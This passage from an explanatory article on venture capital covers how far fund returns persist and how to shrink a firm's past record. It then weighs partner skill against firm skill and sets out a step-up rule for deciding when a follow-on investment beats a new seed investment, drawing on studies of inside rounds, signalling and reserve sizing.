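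Their starting assumptions may also have made firms look more different than they are. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a range of values the researcher considers plausible beforehand. Korteweg and Sørensen assumed with 99 percent probability that the standard deviation of γ lay between 5.4 and 43.1 points a year. They meant this range to be wide enough for the data to determine the result, but their venture estimates were 4.9 and 5.5, near the bottom of the range. If the assumption influenced these estimates, it probably raised them.

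The choice of return measure matters even more. When Korteweg and Sørensen used multiples instead of IRRs, the lasting share for venture funds rose to between 13 and 15 percent. IRRs produce more outliers than multiples because they can reach extreme values when a fund returns some cash very early. Venture funds were still noisier than buyout funds, whose share rose to between 20 and 23 percent.

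"Skill" in this model means any lasting difference in what limited partners receive after fees. It includes good judgement about startups, a reputation that attracts better ones, and a base in a city where many good companies start. A firm that always bought riskier companies could also look skilled, because comparing funds of the same vintage removes only the risk that they all share. An excellent firm that kept the gains through higher fees would look ordinary. Korteweg and Sørensen also assume that a firm's skill, γ, never changes. If it changes when partners leave, the firm's old record is an even weaker guide to its future returns than they estimate.

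### How much of a past lead to expect again

The share of variance that lasts tells an investor how far to discount a good record. Suppose it is 10 percent. In the average of several funds the lasting part stays the same, while the rest partly cancels. Counting the variance of a single fund as 1, the lasting part adds 0.1 to the variance of an average of n funds, and everything else adds 0.9/n. The lasting share of the average is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n), which is the same as

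n × 0.1 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.1)

An investor should expect only a fraction of a firm's observed lead over its peers to recur, and that fraction grows with the number of funds in the firm's record. Statisticians call reducing the lead in this way shrinkage, because it pulls each record towards the average. If a firm's only fund beat its peers by 10 percentage points a year, the investor should expect the next to beat them by 1 point. If five funds beat them by 10 points on average, the expected lead is 3.6 points, and for twenty-one funds it is 7.

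Putting the estimates from the model into the same formula gives these results:

| Lasting share of variance | After 1 fund | After 5 funds | After 21 funds | Funds needed to expect half the lead again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% (venture, IRR) | 5% | 21% | 53% | 19 |
| 10% (illustration) | 10% | 36% | 70% | 9 |
| 14.1% (buyout, IRR) | 14% | 45% | 78% | 7 |
| 15.4% (venture, multiple) | 15% | 48% | 79% | 6 |

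By this formula, skill accounts for about a fifth of a five-fund venture firm's lead using IRRs and almost half using multiples. The formula also assumes that the funds do not overlap and that luck follows a bell curve. Overlapping funds provide less separate information, so an investor should discount their results further. Luck in venture returns is heavily skewed, and the simulations behind the 37 percent figure allowed for this.

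Harris and colleagues' results suggest more persistence than this model does. For successive venture funds with a typical overlap of 5.8 years, the model's estimates imply an ordinary regression coefficient of about 0.09 for IRRs and 0.20 for multiples. Harris and colleagues found 0.345 using PMEs, and 0.229 for funds two places apart, which overlap less. Their sample is American, includes more recent funds and contains only firms that large institutions backed. A PME is also closer to a multiple than to an IRR. If most of the 0.229 reflects lasting differences, such firms would belong below the last row of the table. Even then, after a single top fund, the expected lead of the firm's next fund would be less than a quarter as large.

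### From funds to single deals

A fund's return combines the returns of many deals, so later researchers have applied the same kind of model to individual investments. In *Portfolio Management in Private Equity*, Brown, Fei and Robinson (2023) found that lasting differences between firms accounted for only 4 to 6 percent of the variation in the return of a typical deal, but around 40 percent of the variation in fund returns. In an earlier version, Brown and colleagues described the data as 5,925 private equity investments made worldwide between 1999 and 2016.

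Averaging across deals can explain most of this jump. If the lasting share is 5 percent for a single deal, the shrinkage formula gives 41 percent for a fund of thirteen independent deals. Venture funds hold more than thirteen companies, but one or two often determine the fund's return, so luck averages out less. Deals made in the same years are also not independent. Korteweg and Sørensen warn that single-deal data do not necessarily improve an investor's estimate of a firm's expected return, partly because deals overlap just as funds do.

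Juergens, Braun and Dong extended the model in *Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?* to let firms differ in how much risk they take as well as in their average returns. They found that the gap between the 75th and 25th percentile firms, relative to the market, was 23 to 26 percent for deals and 17 to 21 percent for funds. These returns are before fees, so they are not directly comparable with the 7 to 8 points that limited partners might earn. Firms that took more firm-specific risk did not have higher expected returns. Juergens and colleagues also conclude that investors need many observations to learn how skilled a firm is.

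Some limited partners seem to be better than others at choosing funds. *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* applies the method to institutional investors and reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in skill adds 1 to 2 percentage points to their annual returns, with a stronger effect for venture funds. This is consistent with Korteweg and Sørensen's argument that good firms' returns remain high after fees because few investors can recognise those firms. But an institution with access to sought-after funds would also look skilled, whatever the reason for its access.

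### Partner or firm

A lasting firm effect could come from the firm itself, through its name and procedures, or from the people who work there. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Is a VC Partnership Greater than the Sum of its Partners?*, used startup board seats to track individual partners, including those who changed firms. Both researchers advised and had invested in Correlation Ventures, a venture fund that supplied some of the data and uses statistical methods to pick investments.

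Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf first looked at whether success repeats for the same partner. Overall, 12.5 percent of partners' second investments ended in an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. The figure was 35 percent when the partner's first investment had also gone public and 8 percent when it had not. Boom years and favoured industries explain some of this gap. After adjusting for these and other differences, they found that a one standard deviation better record on the first two investments raised the predicted chance of an IPO on the third by 18 percent in relative terms. The pattern held among partners of the same firm in the same five-year period, so the firm's name alone cannot explain it.

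The 2015 article *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* estimates a separate effect for each partner and each firm, which requires partners who have changed firms. The method attributes a partner's results to the firms if they change after a move and to the partner if they stay the same. The sample contained 2,114 partners at 623 firms, and 603 of the partners had moved. Of the variation in companies' sale or listing values that the model explained, partners accounted for 46 percent and firms for 8 percent. For most measures of success, differences between partners were statistically significant and differences between firms were not. The abstract describes the partner as two to five times as important as the firm.

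These figures probably overstate the partners' effect. Each partner's estimate rests on as few as four investments, so it reflects a good deal of luck, as the sixty firms' records did. There are also more than three times as many partners as firms, so the partner effects can fit more noise. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf tried to correct for this by drawing 1,000 random samples with equal numbers of partners and firms. The ratio fell to about two to one, and the firm effects were still not statistically significant.

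Partners also do not move between firms at random. The partner mattered about six times as much as the firm among those who moved to firms with a worse record of IPOs, and about 2.5 times as much among those who moved to better firms. Either the better firms helped more, or partners moved up when they expected a particular firm to help them. If partners who stayed depended more on their firms than those who left, the method would understate what firms contribute. And if every established firm gave its partners the same advantages, the estimated firm effects would be zero, however valuable those advantages were.

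Later evidence still suggests that skill lies more with individual investors than with their firms. Jackson and Strebulaev collected data on more than 100,000 people at American venture firms and found that an investment was about 2 percentage points more likely to succeed if the investor had one earlier success, and about 7 points more likely after five. They cannot tell whether these investors choose better companies or help them more, and they attribute part of the most famous investors' advantage to better access. In buyouts, Braun, Jenkinson and Urban (2022) also found skill in individual managers, and suggest that a growing firm can protect its returns by giving its most skilled people more money to invest.

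Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that limited partners can rely on a venture partner's record when that partner leaves to start a new firm. But those records are short, since the median partner in their data held four board seats. According to Jackson and Strebulaev, Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf's 2015 article attributes 12 percent of the variation in whether a startup goes public to the partner. At that share, the shrinkage formula suggests that only about a third of a partner's lead over the average after four investments should be expected to continue.

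## When a second investment is worth more than a new one

A venture firm's past returns are a poor guide to how its next fund will perform, and its partners also struggle to identify the best startups when they first invest. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one successful firm gave startups at the time of the first investment with the eventual returns. The correlation was only 0.1, and the scores of the best performers were not statistically different from those of the failures. A firm learns more by investing a little, watching the company for a year or two and then deciding whether to invest again. Whether that second investment is worth more than a new one depends on how much the firm has learned and how far the share price has risen since the first.

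### Paying to find out

Investors call it staging when they give money in steps and decide at each step whether to continue. Kerr and colleagues explain its value with a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. The average payoff is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose a test comes out well 10 percent of the time, and after a good result the project has a 10 percent chance of working. It is then worth $1,000 on average and still costs $110, a gain of $890. After a bad result, the investor stops and spends nothing more. The test is therefore worth 10 percent of $890, or $89, and any investor who can run it for less should do so.

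A venture firm's first investment gives it information about the company and the right, but not the obligation, to invest again. Economists call this right a real option. It is most valuable where tests are cheap and informative, as in software. A new way of producing solar power or biofuel may need a full-sized plant before anyone knows whether it is profitable, and Kerr and colleagues report that venture firms largely stopped funding companies developing these technologies after a short burst of investment.

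Investing in stages also protects investors from founders who would keep spending after their company's prospects have gone. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested this idea on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending and more of their value in future growth. Such companies are hard to judge from outside and leave little to sell if they fail.

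The option to decide later whether to reinvest is worth nothing to an investor who always reinvests. Some of the best venture firms abandon companies most often, according to Kerr and colleagues, while managers in large corporations often keep weak projects alive to protect their careers. Many venture firms bring in a new investor at each round, partly so that someone with no stake in the earlier decision judges the company.

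The cost of the $110 project stays the same after a good test, so the investor keeps the whole gain. A startup, however, sells new shares at a higher price after good news, and the early investor has to pay that price too.

### How large a price step-up the news can justify

Suppose a firm makes ten seed investments of $1 million each. One will return 50 times its cost and nine will return nothing, so the average return is 5 times cost. A year later, the future winner and two of the companies that will fail look promising. The firm cannot tell these three apart, so each has a 1 in 3 chance of being the winner, compared with 1 in 10 at the start.

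If the share price had not moved, another $1 million in one of the three would return 16.7 times its cost on average, a third of 50. At a higher price, the same money buys fewer shares, so the average return is 16.7 divided by the price step-up.

| Price step-up | Average return on a second investment | Average return on a new seed investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
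| 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 16.7 | 1 | 5 |

The second investment returns more than a new one only if the step-up is below 3.3. At a step-up of 5, it still more than triples the money, so it will probably look like a good decision afterwards, but the fund would have done better with another seed investment. At 16.7, the fund only gets its money back.

For the general rule, let p be a new company's chance of success, q the chance of a company that looks good a year later, M the multiple that a winner returns on the seed price, and s the step-up. The second investment returns qM/s on average and the new one returns pM. The M cancels, so the fund should follow on only if

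s < q/p

A second investment is worth more than a new one only if the share price has risen proportionally less than the company's odds of success. If news about the company also changes how large the win could be, the average final value of a share divided by its price today must exceed the average multiple of the best new investment available.

The ratio q/p measures how informative the early signal is. By Bayes' rule, it equals the share of winners that look good at the time of the decision divided by the share of all companies that do. In the example, this is 100 percent over 30 percent, or 3.3. If a winner had only a 60 percent chance of looking good by then, the limit would fall to 2. If every company looked good after a year, the limit would be 1. Kerr and colleagues mention a much more informative signal in biotechnology, where an early experiment can raise a drug's chance of becoming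 a blockbuster from 0.1 to 5 percent. That would justify a step-up of 50.

In the earlier example, the payroll startup's price was 3 times its seed price at Series A and 8 times at Series B. If the startup had a 10 percent chance of success at seed, the firm would need to think that chance had risen to 80 percent by Series B to prefer investing in it again over making a new seed investment.

The rule also explains why following on reduced the chance of a high return in a simulation by four employees of the venture firm Moonfire. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) drew returns from a distribution fitted to past deals and gave each fund a reserve of half its money, which it used to follow on in every company at a step-up of 3. The chance of a high return dropped sharply. A fund that follows on in every company uses no signal and pays three times the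 seed price, so each reserve dollar earns a third of what a seed dollar earns, and the fund's average return falls by a third.

Farina and colleagues then let the fund choose which companies to invest in again. It followed on in 70 percent of the companies that would lose money and 90 percent of those that would make money, which is still a very weak signal. About two thirds of the companies in their distribution lose money, so under the rule the step-up should be at most 1.2, but they kept it at 3. Following on still lowered returns, although larger portfolios usually softened the effect. The simulation therefore shows what happens when a firm pays far more than its information is worth, which actual firms may or may not do.

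### Time, dilution, risk and room to buy

The simple rule ignores time, among other things that matter in a real fund. If the winner is sold nine years after its seed round, a new seed investment that returns 5 times earns about 19.6 percent a year. Money added a year later is invested for only eight years, so it needs to return 4.2 times to earn the same rate. This raises the limit on the step-up from 3.3 to 4.0. A firm that cares only about its fund's multiple would ignore this difference.

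Later rounds dilute seed shares and Series A shares equally, so a firm that compares share prices doesn't need to correct for dilution. Comparing company valuations instead gives the wrong answer. The payroll startup was worth $10 million after its seed round and $37.5 million after its Series A, a ratio of 3.75. But $7.5 million of the later value came from selling 2.5 million new shares, and the share price only tripled. With a limit of 3.3, a firm that compared valuations would wrongly have turned the round down.

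Later shares are often safer, too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Coordination Frictions in Venture Capital Syndicates* (2018) that later investors commonly get their money back before earlier ones if the company is sold for a low price. Suppose the two failures in the example each repaid half of the second investment. The average return would rise by a third of the money invested. At a step-up of 5, it would rise from 3.3 to 3.7 times, which is still below 5 times. At a step-up of 16.7, an investment that would have broken even would return 1.3 times.

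Follow-on investments can be more or less risky than new ones. Three new seed investments, each with a 10 percent chance of success, have a 73 percent chance of returning nothing. The same money split equally among the three good-looking companies is certain to back the winner and returns 3.3 times the amount invested at a step-up of 5. In practice, a fund cannot be certain that one of the three will succeed. Because it already holds shares in these companies, it loses both investments if it has misjudged them.

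Firms cannot always buy as much as they want at the better price. A pro rata right covered only a tenth of the payroll startup's Series A, or $750,000. Keeping the same stake at Series B cost $2.5 million, so more than three quarters of the follow-on money went in at the step-up of 8. Rounds get larger as companies grow, so a large reserve tends to end up in the most expensive shares.

The return on a new investment also depends on the size of the fund. If a firm's first ten seed investments return 5 times on average, an eleventh may return less, because the firm may run out of good startups or of time to advise them. If the next new investment would return only 3 times, the limit on the step-up rises to 5.6. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a $300 million fund that might hold about 20 companies because its partners have no time for more. Such a fund gains little from spreading its money further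 and more from owning a larger share of a winner.

After a few years, a fund's contract usually bars it from investing in new companies. From then on, the firm can only invest more in companies it already holds or leave the money with the limited partners. It therefore has to choose between old and new companies earlier, when it decides how much to reserve for follow-on investments.

### When the price is too low or too high

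Even a fair price can be too high for a seed fund. Later investors usually accept lower returns because the company has become less risky. An investor who accepts an average return of 3 times the money will pay a step-up of up to 5.6 for one of the three good-looking companies. A seed fund that can earn 5 times elsewhere should leave the shares to that investor.

An existing investor, or insider, may know more about a company than its price reflects. The insider sees how well the team works and reacts to trouble, which audited accounts do not show. Suppose this knowledge lets the insider rule out one of the two failures among three companies. Each of the other two then has a 1 in 2 chance of success, and the insider can pay a step-up of up to 5, while outsiders still see a 1 in 3 chance. Outsiders who know they are at a disadvantage may bid less, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that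 insiders can then buy cheaply at the founders' expense.

This advantage shrinks when rounds follow one another quickly. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Walk (2026) writes that when he and his partners started the seed firm Homebrew in 2012 and 2013, investors expected to have 12 to 24 months of inside information before the next round. He now sees new rounds within weeks or months of the first, before much has happened to distinguish a future winner from a company with a fast start.

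Walk also thinks that competition now pushes prices too high. The price used to be set by a Series A firm that had return goals similar to the seed fund's and experience valuing such companies. Today many rounds attract firms with billions of dollars and lower return targets, and he compares the result to an auction. He relies on his own experience and gives no figures. If he is right, the effect matters under the rule because investors with more money competing for the same three companies raise the step-up without improving anyone's information about them.

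Insiders may also be able to invest more in weak companies than in strong ones. Walk has seen founders and new investors ignore early investors or press them to give up part of their pro rata right, because everyone wants a share of a popular round. In a weak company, nobody objects if early investors buy their full amount. Suppose the fund in the example tries to put $1 million into each of the three good-looking companies, but the winner accepts only $0.5 million. The winner then receives 20 percent of the $2.5 million invested, instead of 33 percent of $3 million, and the highest step-up worth paying falls from 3.3 to 2.

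Economists call this adverse selection. The offers that are easy to accept are worse than average, as when someone sells a used car knowing its faults. Outsiders also face it when a company's existing investors are happy to let them invest. A venture firm can measure its exposure by comparing how much it was allowed to buy in its best and worst companies. If it was allowed to buy less in the best ones, it should lower the maximum step-up in valuation it will accept.

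### Why other investors worry when an insider declines

An insider that declines to invest may have seen something bad. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf add that it also wants the highest possible price, because a high price dilutes it less, while an insider that also invests has a reason to keep the price reasonable. A new investor therefore has two reasons to distrust a round that the insiders avoid, and a sound company may go bankrupt because one early investor left for reasons unrelated to the company. Founders often hear warnings about corporate venture arms, which can lose interest in a startup when the parent company changes its priorities.

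This possibility can erase the gain from declining. Suppose a fund declines a second $1 million investment at a step-up of 5 and makes a new seed investment instead. It gains about $1.7 million on average, because the new investment returns 5 times its money and the second investment would have returned 3.3 times. But the fund's original $1 million stake in the good-looking company is worth $16.7 million on average. If the refusal lowers that company's chance of success by a tenth, the stake loses about $1.7 million, as much as the fund gained by declining.

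The warning is probably stronger when it comes from a large fund. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare the $300 million fund with one of $30 million that can spend about $2 million on each company. A founder may insist on a first cheque of $1 million, which is half of what the small fund can spend, so the small fund has good reason to help a struggling company change course. The large fund loses little by dropping the company. A venture investor warned his friend, the founder of the startup Punchtab, that he would not fund a company whose large seed investor had walked away.

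Some funds avoid the problem by giving up the choice of whether to follow on. Founders Collective, a seed firm, never buys in the Series A, so other investors learn nothing from its absence. Other firms announce in advance that they will follow on only if another venture firm invests at least a certain amount at a certain valuation. The drawback of both policies is that the firm can no longer act on what it knows privately.

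Walk considers the danger "minimal and overblown", and two counts of startup financings seem to support him. The venture investor Tunguz examined about 3,700 startups that had raised seed rounds, using the startup database Crunchbase. He reports that among those with a venture firm as a seed investor, insiders led the Series A in 26 percent and outsiders in 28 percent, in rounds of nearly the same size. His count of 351 insider-led rounds suggests that the 26 percent is a share of the startups that reached a Series A, rather than of all those seeded. If so, outsiders led about three quarters of these rounds, which would strengthen Walk's case.

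*We're Overthinking Seed Round Signaling Effects*, a post on the blog forEntrepreneurs, describes a smaller count by two investors at the venture firm Matrix. They looked at 70 companies that raised a Series A in 2018 from one of the 30 venture firms they considered most important. In about a fifth of the cases, another of the 30 had invested at seed but did not lead the Series A.

Neither count settles the question, since both the comparison of round sizes and the Matrix data leave out companies that failed to raise money because an insider declined. An insider that lets someone else lead may also still buy its pro rata share, which reassures the new investor. But the counts do show that outsiders often compete with a well-informed insider for a company, so founders need not fear that having a venture firm among the seed investors will drive others away.

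### Holding a fixed fraction

An insider that can choose how much to buy also has a reason to mislead others about the price. Suppose the payroll startup still needs $7.5 million for its Series A, but the price could be $3 or $1.50 a share. The fund owns 10 percent before the round.

| Part of the round the fund buys | Cost to the fund | Stake afterwards at $3 | Stake afterwards at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
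| None | $0 | 8% | 6.7% |
| One tenth | $750,000 | 10% | 10% |
| All | $7.5 million | 28% | 40% |

A fund benefits from a high price if it buys none of the round and from a low price if it buys all of it. A fund that buys exactly a tenth of the round pays $750,000 and keeps its 10 percent stake at either price, so it gains nothing by talking the price up or down. Because it pays a tenth of the cost of continuing and receives a tenth of the proceeds, continuing is good for the fund exactly when it is good for all the investors together.

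Admati and Pfleiderer proved a general version of this result in *Robust Financial Contracting and the Role of Venture Capitalists* (1994). In their model, an inside investor always makes the best decision about whether to continue a project if it has a fixed-fraction contract, which gives it a fixed fraction of the project's payoff and requires it to finance the same fraction of every later investment. Under any other contract, it would sometimes continue a project that should stop or stop one that should continue.

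A pro rata right resembles this contract but doesn't oblige the fund to invest. The freedom to decline makes the right valuable under the step-up rule, and it also leads others to read a refusal as bad news. A binding contract would remove that signal, but the fund would sometimes have to pay more than it thinks the shares are worth. It would also need enough money for every round, which a small seed fund rarely has.

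Some evidence suggests that venture firms come close to holding the fixed fraction in practice. Lerner (1994) studied 271 private biotechnology companies and found that a venture investor's stake often stayed constant through later rounds because the investors shared those rounds among themselves. Firms might do this for other reasons, such as keeping their influence on the board, so the pattern does not confirm the theory.

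### Offence and defence

Firms spend their reserves on offensive and defensive investments. Offensive investments buy more of the companies that look like winners, and the step-up rule applies to them directly. The rule applies differently to defensive investments, which protect a stake the fund already has, for example by rescuing a company that cannot find a new investor or by buying shares to avoid a penalty for declining to invest.

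The penalty comes from what investors call a pay-to-play clause, which takes rights away from investors who do not buy their pro rata share. In severe versions, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain, every ten of their preferred shares become one common share, which has fewer rights. Suppose the payroll startup had stumbled and had to sell 5 million new shares at 50 cents. The fund's share of the round costs $250,000 and buys 500,000 shares. If investors expect each share to be worth $1.50 in the end, the fund's choices look like this:

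| | Fund invests $250,000 | Fund declines, no clause | Fund declines, ten-for-one clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held afterwards | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected final value | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | $150,000 |

Without the clause, investing adds $750,000 to the expected final value, or 3 times the cost, and a new seed investment would be better. With the clause, it adds $2.1 million, or 8.4 times the cost. The company's prospects are the same in both cases, but the clause makes declining expensive, so most investors pay and the clause is seldom enforced.

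The value of a rescue investment also depends on whether the company would survive without it. Suppose a company has a 1 in 20 chance of returning 50 times the seed price if it receives another $1 million at that price, and no chance otherwise. The new shares are worth $2.5 million on average, and so is the fund's original $1 million stake. If nobody else would invest, the fund gains both amounts by rescuing the company, a return of 5 times the cost of the rescue and as much as a new seed investment would return. If another investor would have stepped in, the original stake would have kept its value anyway, and the second million returns only 2.5 times. The first million is already spent, so it doesn't count as a cost in either case.

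Defensive reserves matter most when new investors are scarce. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, venture firms kept their cash for companies they already held, and even startups that were making progress raised little from other investors. A fund that still had reserves could save a good company and buy more of it at a low price, with few rivals. Startups could protect themselves by raising more in each round, but investors would then have fewer chances to stop funding them.

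Walk suggests that early-stage funds of $100 million or less should hold almost no reserves, although the convention when he started was 20 to 50 percent of the fund. He would still follow on when a company could grow another 50 or 100 times in value from a fair price, or when the firm rates it much more highly than the market does. Each follow-on would have to be a better use of the fund's money than a new investment, instead of drawing on money set aside for existing companies. This fits the step-up rule for offensive investments, but it leaves a fund more exposed in a crisis, when companies need rescuing and new money is hard to find.

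The firm's own interests can distort rescue decisions. A firm that is about to raise its next fund may keep a weak company alive to avoid reporting a loss. The firm may also be tempted to gamble, because it gains a fifth of any profit but typically bears only about 1 percent of any loss. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give the example of a fund that owns 40 percent of a startup with an offer of $80 million. Its $32 million share would repay a $30 million fund in full, so the partners would probably sell. The same share would repay only about a tenth of a $300 million fund, and its partners would be more tempted to invest again in the hope of a $300 million sale, even at the risk that the startup fails completely.

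## What funds have earned by following on

The step-up rule shows when a second investment should beat a new one, but not how often firms get the decision right. Measuring that would require comparing what each fund earned on its first cheques with what it earned on its follow-on cheques. No academic study since 2020 appears to have done this, and one obstacle is that share prices are rarely public. Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020), in *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate*, followed 17,242 startups that raised their first round between 1980 and 2006. They had the amount raised for more than 97 percent of the rounds, but lacked the company's valuation for 76.3 percent. They could therefore calculate the return to all investors together, an IRR of 22 percent, but not the return to investors in any particular round.

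### Rounds without a new investor

In an inside round, a startup's existing investors provide all the money. *Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev, 2015) compares these rounds with outside rounds, in which new investors also take part. Companies that raised inside rounds were more likely to fail and less likely to go public, and their investors got back a lower multiple of the cash they invested.

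*Do VCs use inside rounds to dilute founders?* (Broughman and Fried, 2012) found that, in a hand-collected sample of Silicon Valley startups, venture firms generally used inside rounds as a backstop for companies that could not attract new money. If firms had mostly used these rounds to buy more of their best companies before outsiders noticed them, the rounds should have done better than outside ones. The study also found little sign that insiders used their position to buy shares cheaply at the founders' expense. They paid relatively high prices, perhaps to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Under the step-up rule, paying a high price for a company with poor prospects is the worst use of a reserve.

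Rhodes-Kropf and his co-authors considered several explanations for the poor results, including errors in the measured returns, a shortage of capital, and escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to keep funding a failing project because one has already put so much into it. The strong link between inside rounds and bad outcomes remained after they explored all of these.

This comparison covers two kinds of follow-on investment, so it does not show that follow-ons do worse than new investments. Insiders often use their pro rata rights to buy part of an outside round too, and those purchases did better. The outsiders' refusal to invest may also predict failure without causing it, since a weak company would probably have done badly whoever funded its next year. A low multiple on an inside round can also understate the round's value to the fund when the new money saves an older stake.

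Some inside rounds probably do much better than the average. Fred Wilson, a venture investor, argues in AVC's *On Getting An Outside Lead* that when a firm is convinced one of its companies is doing really well, it should have the courage to offer to lead the next round itself. The firm needs enough money in reserve to do so, and the founder may still prefer a new investor. Making this offer more often might improve the average for inside rounds, but only if firms chose the right companies.

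### Why firms keep paying

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, combined a qualitative study of how venture firms make decisions with data on American venture investments from 1989 to 2004. She found that firms were less likely to stop funding a company the more of its rounds they had joined, even though expected returns fell from round to round.

An earlier paper, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, applied a similar idea to investments from 1989 to 2001. It is based on the argument that if firms stop investing at the right time, their decisions to continue should follow the same pattern over time as their companies' successes. A firm that keeps investing long after successes have become rare is stopping too late.

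Returns should fall somewhat as a company becomes safer, and a firm has less reason to drop a company at the next review if it has already passed several, so falling returns alone do not prove a mistake. The size of the error is therefore uncertain, and Guler's explanation of why firms continue matters as much as the pattern. She points to politics inside the firm and pressure from co-investors and limited partners, which may lead a firm to continue regardless of the return it expects. A colleague who summarised her work on Thought Sparks adds the wish to look good to peers and a reluctance to admit defeat.

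Guler also warns that safeguards against one person's bias can create new pressures. A new investor may judge a round afresh, but after joining, it too wants the other investors to keep funding the company.

In a companion chapter, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options*, Guler (2007) found that a firm's experience in a company's industry, its experience with IPOs and its distance from the company helped explain how it treated unsuccessful companies, but not how it treated successful ones. She suggests that all investors can read signs of progress fairly easily, while signs of failure are more ambiguous. If so, a firm has little advantage in spotting its winners, because rival bidders can spot them too, and has more to gain from knowing when to stop investing.

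Venture investors know this problem well. LifeSciVC's *Sunk Costs Don't Matter in Venture, Until They Do* (2011) attributes much lost value to it, as investors who are financially and emotionally committed to a deal keep hoping for an unlikely rescue. In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), Wilson gives the textbook remedy of judging each new investment only by what that investment will return.

Yet his own firm had followed on in all of its seed investments. Most of these follow-ons were good, he writes, but the firm made a few bad ones to protect its reputation and deliberately kept them small. In the hypothetical fund with forty companies and a $40 million reserve, investing $100,000 in each of twenty weak companies would cost $2 million, a twentieth of the reserve. That may be a fair price for founders' goodwill, but a firm that does not set such a limit in advance can spend far more without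 deciding to.

### Simulating the choice

AngelList records the prices that investors on its platform pay, so it can test follow-on strategies in a way most academics cannot. Othman (2019), in *Should Seed Investors Follow On?*, used its database to run 10,000 simulations of three strategies: never following on, always following on at Series A, and doing so only if the seed investment has at least doubled in value. His article describes the design, and the results are in a separate report.

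A fund that always follows on at Series A is still being selective, because most seeded startups never raise one. Walker (2026), in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, examined 12,249 seed rounds from companies on Carta and found that 32.6 percent of the startups that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019 had gone on to a Series A. If every eventual winner were among them, a Series A company would be about three times as likely to win as a newly seeded one. Under the step-up rule, a fund could then pay up to about three times the seed price.

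The doubling strategy requires a minimum price rise, whereas the rule sets a maximum. Investors who use the doubling strategy skip companies whose price has barely moved and buy those that have become more expensive. This beats new seed investments only if prices tend to rise more slowly than companies' prospects improve. Past data can show whether this happened, but a simulation based on one platform over a few boom years cannot show that it will happen again.

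Farina and colleagues also varied the size of the reserve from zero to 90 percent, in a fund that follows on in every company at a step-up of 3. Each increase raised the chance of losing money. A fund with 50 companies and no reserve was as risky as one with 90 companies and a 20 percent reserve. Adding companies sometimes restored the chance of doubling the fund, but never the chance of returning five times its money. Farina and colleagues advise firms to reserve as little as possible, but this advice follows largely from their assumption that the fund follows on in every company.

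### Whether investors put more into the right companies

Firms also put more money into some startups than others when they write their first cheques. *The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025) compares the cheque sizes and results of more than 15,000 seed investments made on AngelList through 2022. It includes only investors who made at least five in a year, and compares each cheque with the investor's median for that year. About 80 percent of the cheques were typical in size.

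| Cheque | Size compared with the investor's median that year | Average multiple compared with typical cheques | Share of cheques that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Less than half | 1.17 times | Highest |
| Typical | Half to twice | 1 | Between the two |
| Large | More than twice | 1.01 times | Lowest |

Investors told Othman that they mostly wrote small cheques because other investors had taken most of a popular round, so he attributes the small cheques' success to getting into such rounds. The conviction that led investors to write large cheques added almost nothing.

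Othman then tested whether some investors were consistently good at choosing cheque sizes. He randomly reassigned each investor's cheques among the same companies 1,000 times and ranked the real portfolio against the shuffled ones. An investor who was good at sizing cheques would usually rank above the 50th percentile.

He found 56 investors with at least ten seed investments before 2020 and at least ten afterwards. Their average rank was below 50 in both periods, and the correlation between an investor's two ranks was −0.12. With so few investors, the true correlation could lie between about −0.4 and 0.15, which rules out strong persistence but not weak persistence. Only three investors ranked above the 60th percentile in both periods, compared with about nine expected by chance. The shortfall fits the finding that investors often got their smallest cheques into the best companies.

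These results bear on reserves only indirectly, because Othman left out follow-on cheques. An investor who cannot tell at the start which startup deserves twice the money may be able to tell a year later, and the only reason to hold a reserve is to use that later knowledge. The returns are before fees, and Othman valued the companies as of July 2025, when many had not been sold. AngelList also makes money from the kind of investor he studied.

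### What happened after a Series B

Walker (2026), in *VC Reserves for Follow-On Can Hurt More Than Help*, studied 547 companies on Carta that raised a Series B in 2018 and asked whether their seed investors should have bought more shares in that round. He found that 39 percent never exceeded their Series B valuation, and 66 percent never exceeded twice that valuation. Walker notes that many seed funds reserve 40 to 50 percent of their capital for follow-on investments, and says he would reserve about 10 percent. He thinks seed investors might do better to sell part of their stake or keep all of it.

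The other 34 percent matter most, and the count does not show how much they returned. If the 39 percent returned half their investors' money and the next 27 percent returned 1.5 times, the remaining companies would need to return about 7 times on average for investors to triple their money overall. A few very large successes could produce that average, and Walker himself gives the design software company Figma as an example where investing more was probably right.

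He also gives no comparable figures for first investments, which often fail too. About 55 percent of the startups that Kerr and colleagues studied closed at a loss. An investment strategy in which 39 percent of companies never grew in value could therefore be good or bad. A seed investor also wouldn't have invested in all 547 companies, but one who knew no more than the market would have done no better on average than by investing in all of them.

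Walker's count probably overstates the returns from companies that kept growing, because it relies on company valuations. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research that found an upward bias in later-stage valuations. These valuations usually treat all shares as equal, although the newest shares often have better terms. They also include new investors' cash, so a company worth twice its Series B value may have made its Series B investors much less than twice their money.

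### The argument for large reserves and the argument for none

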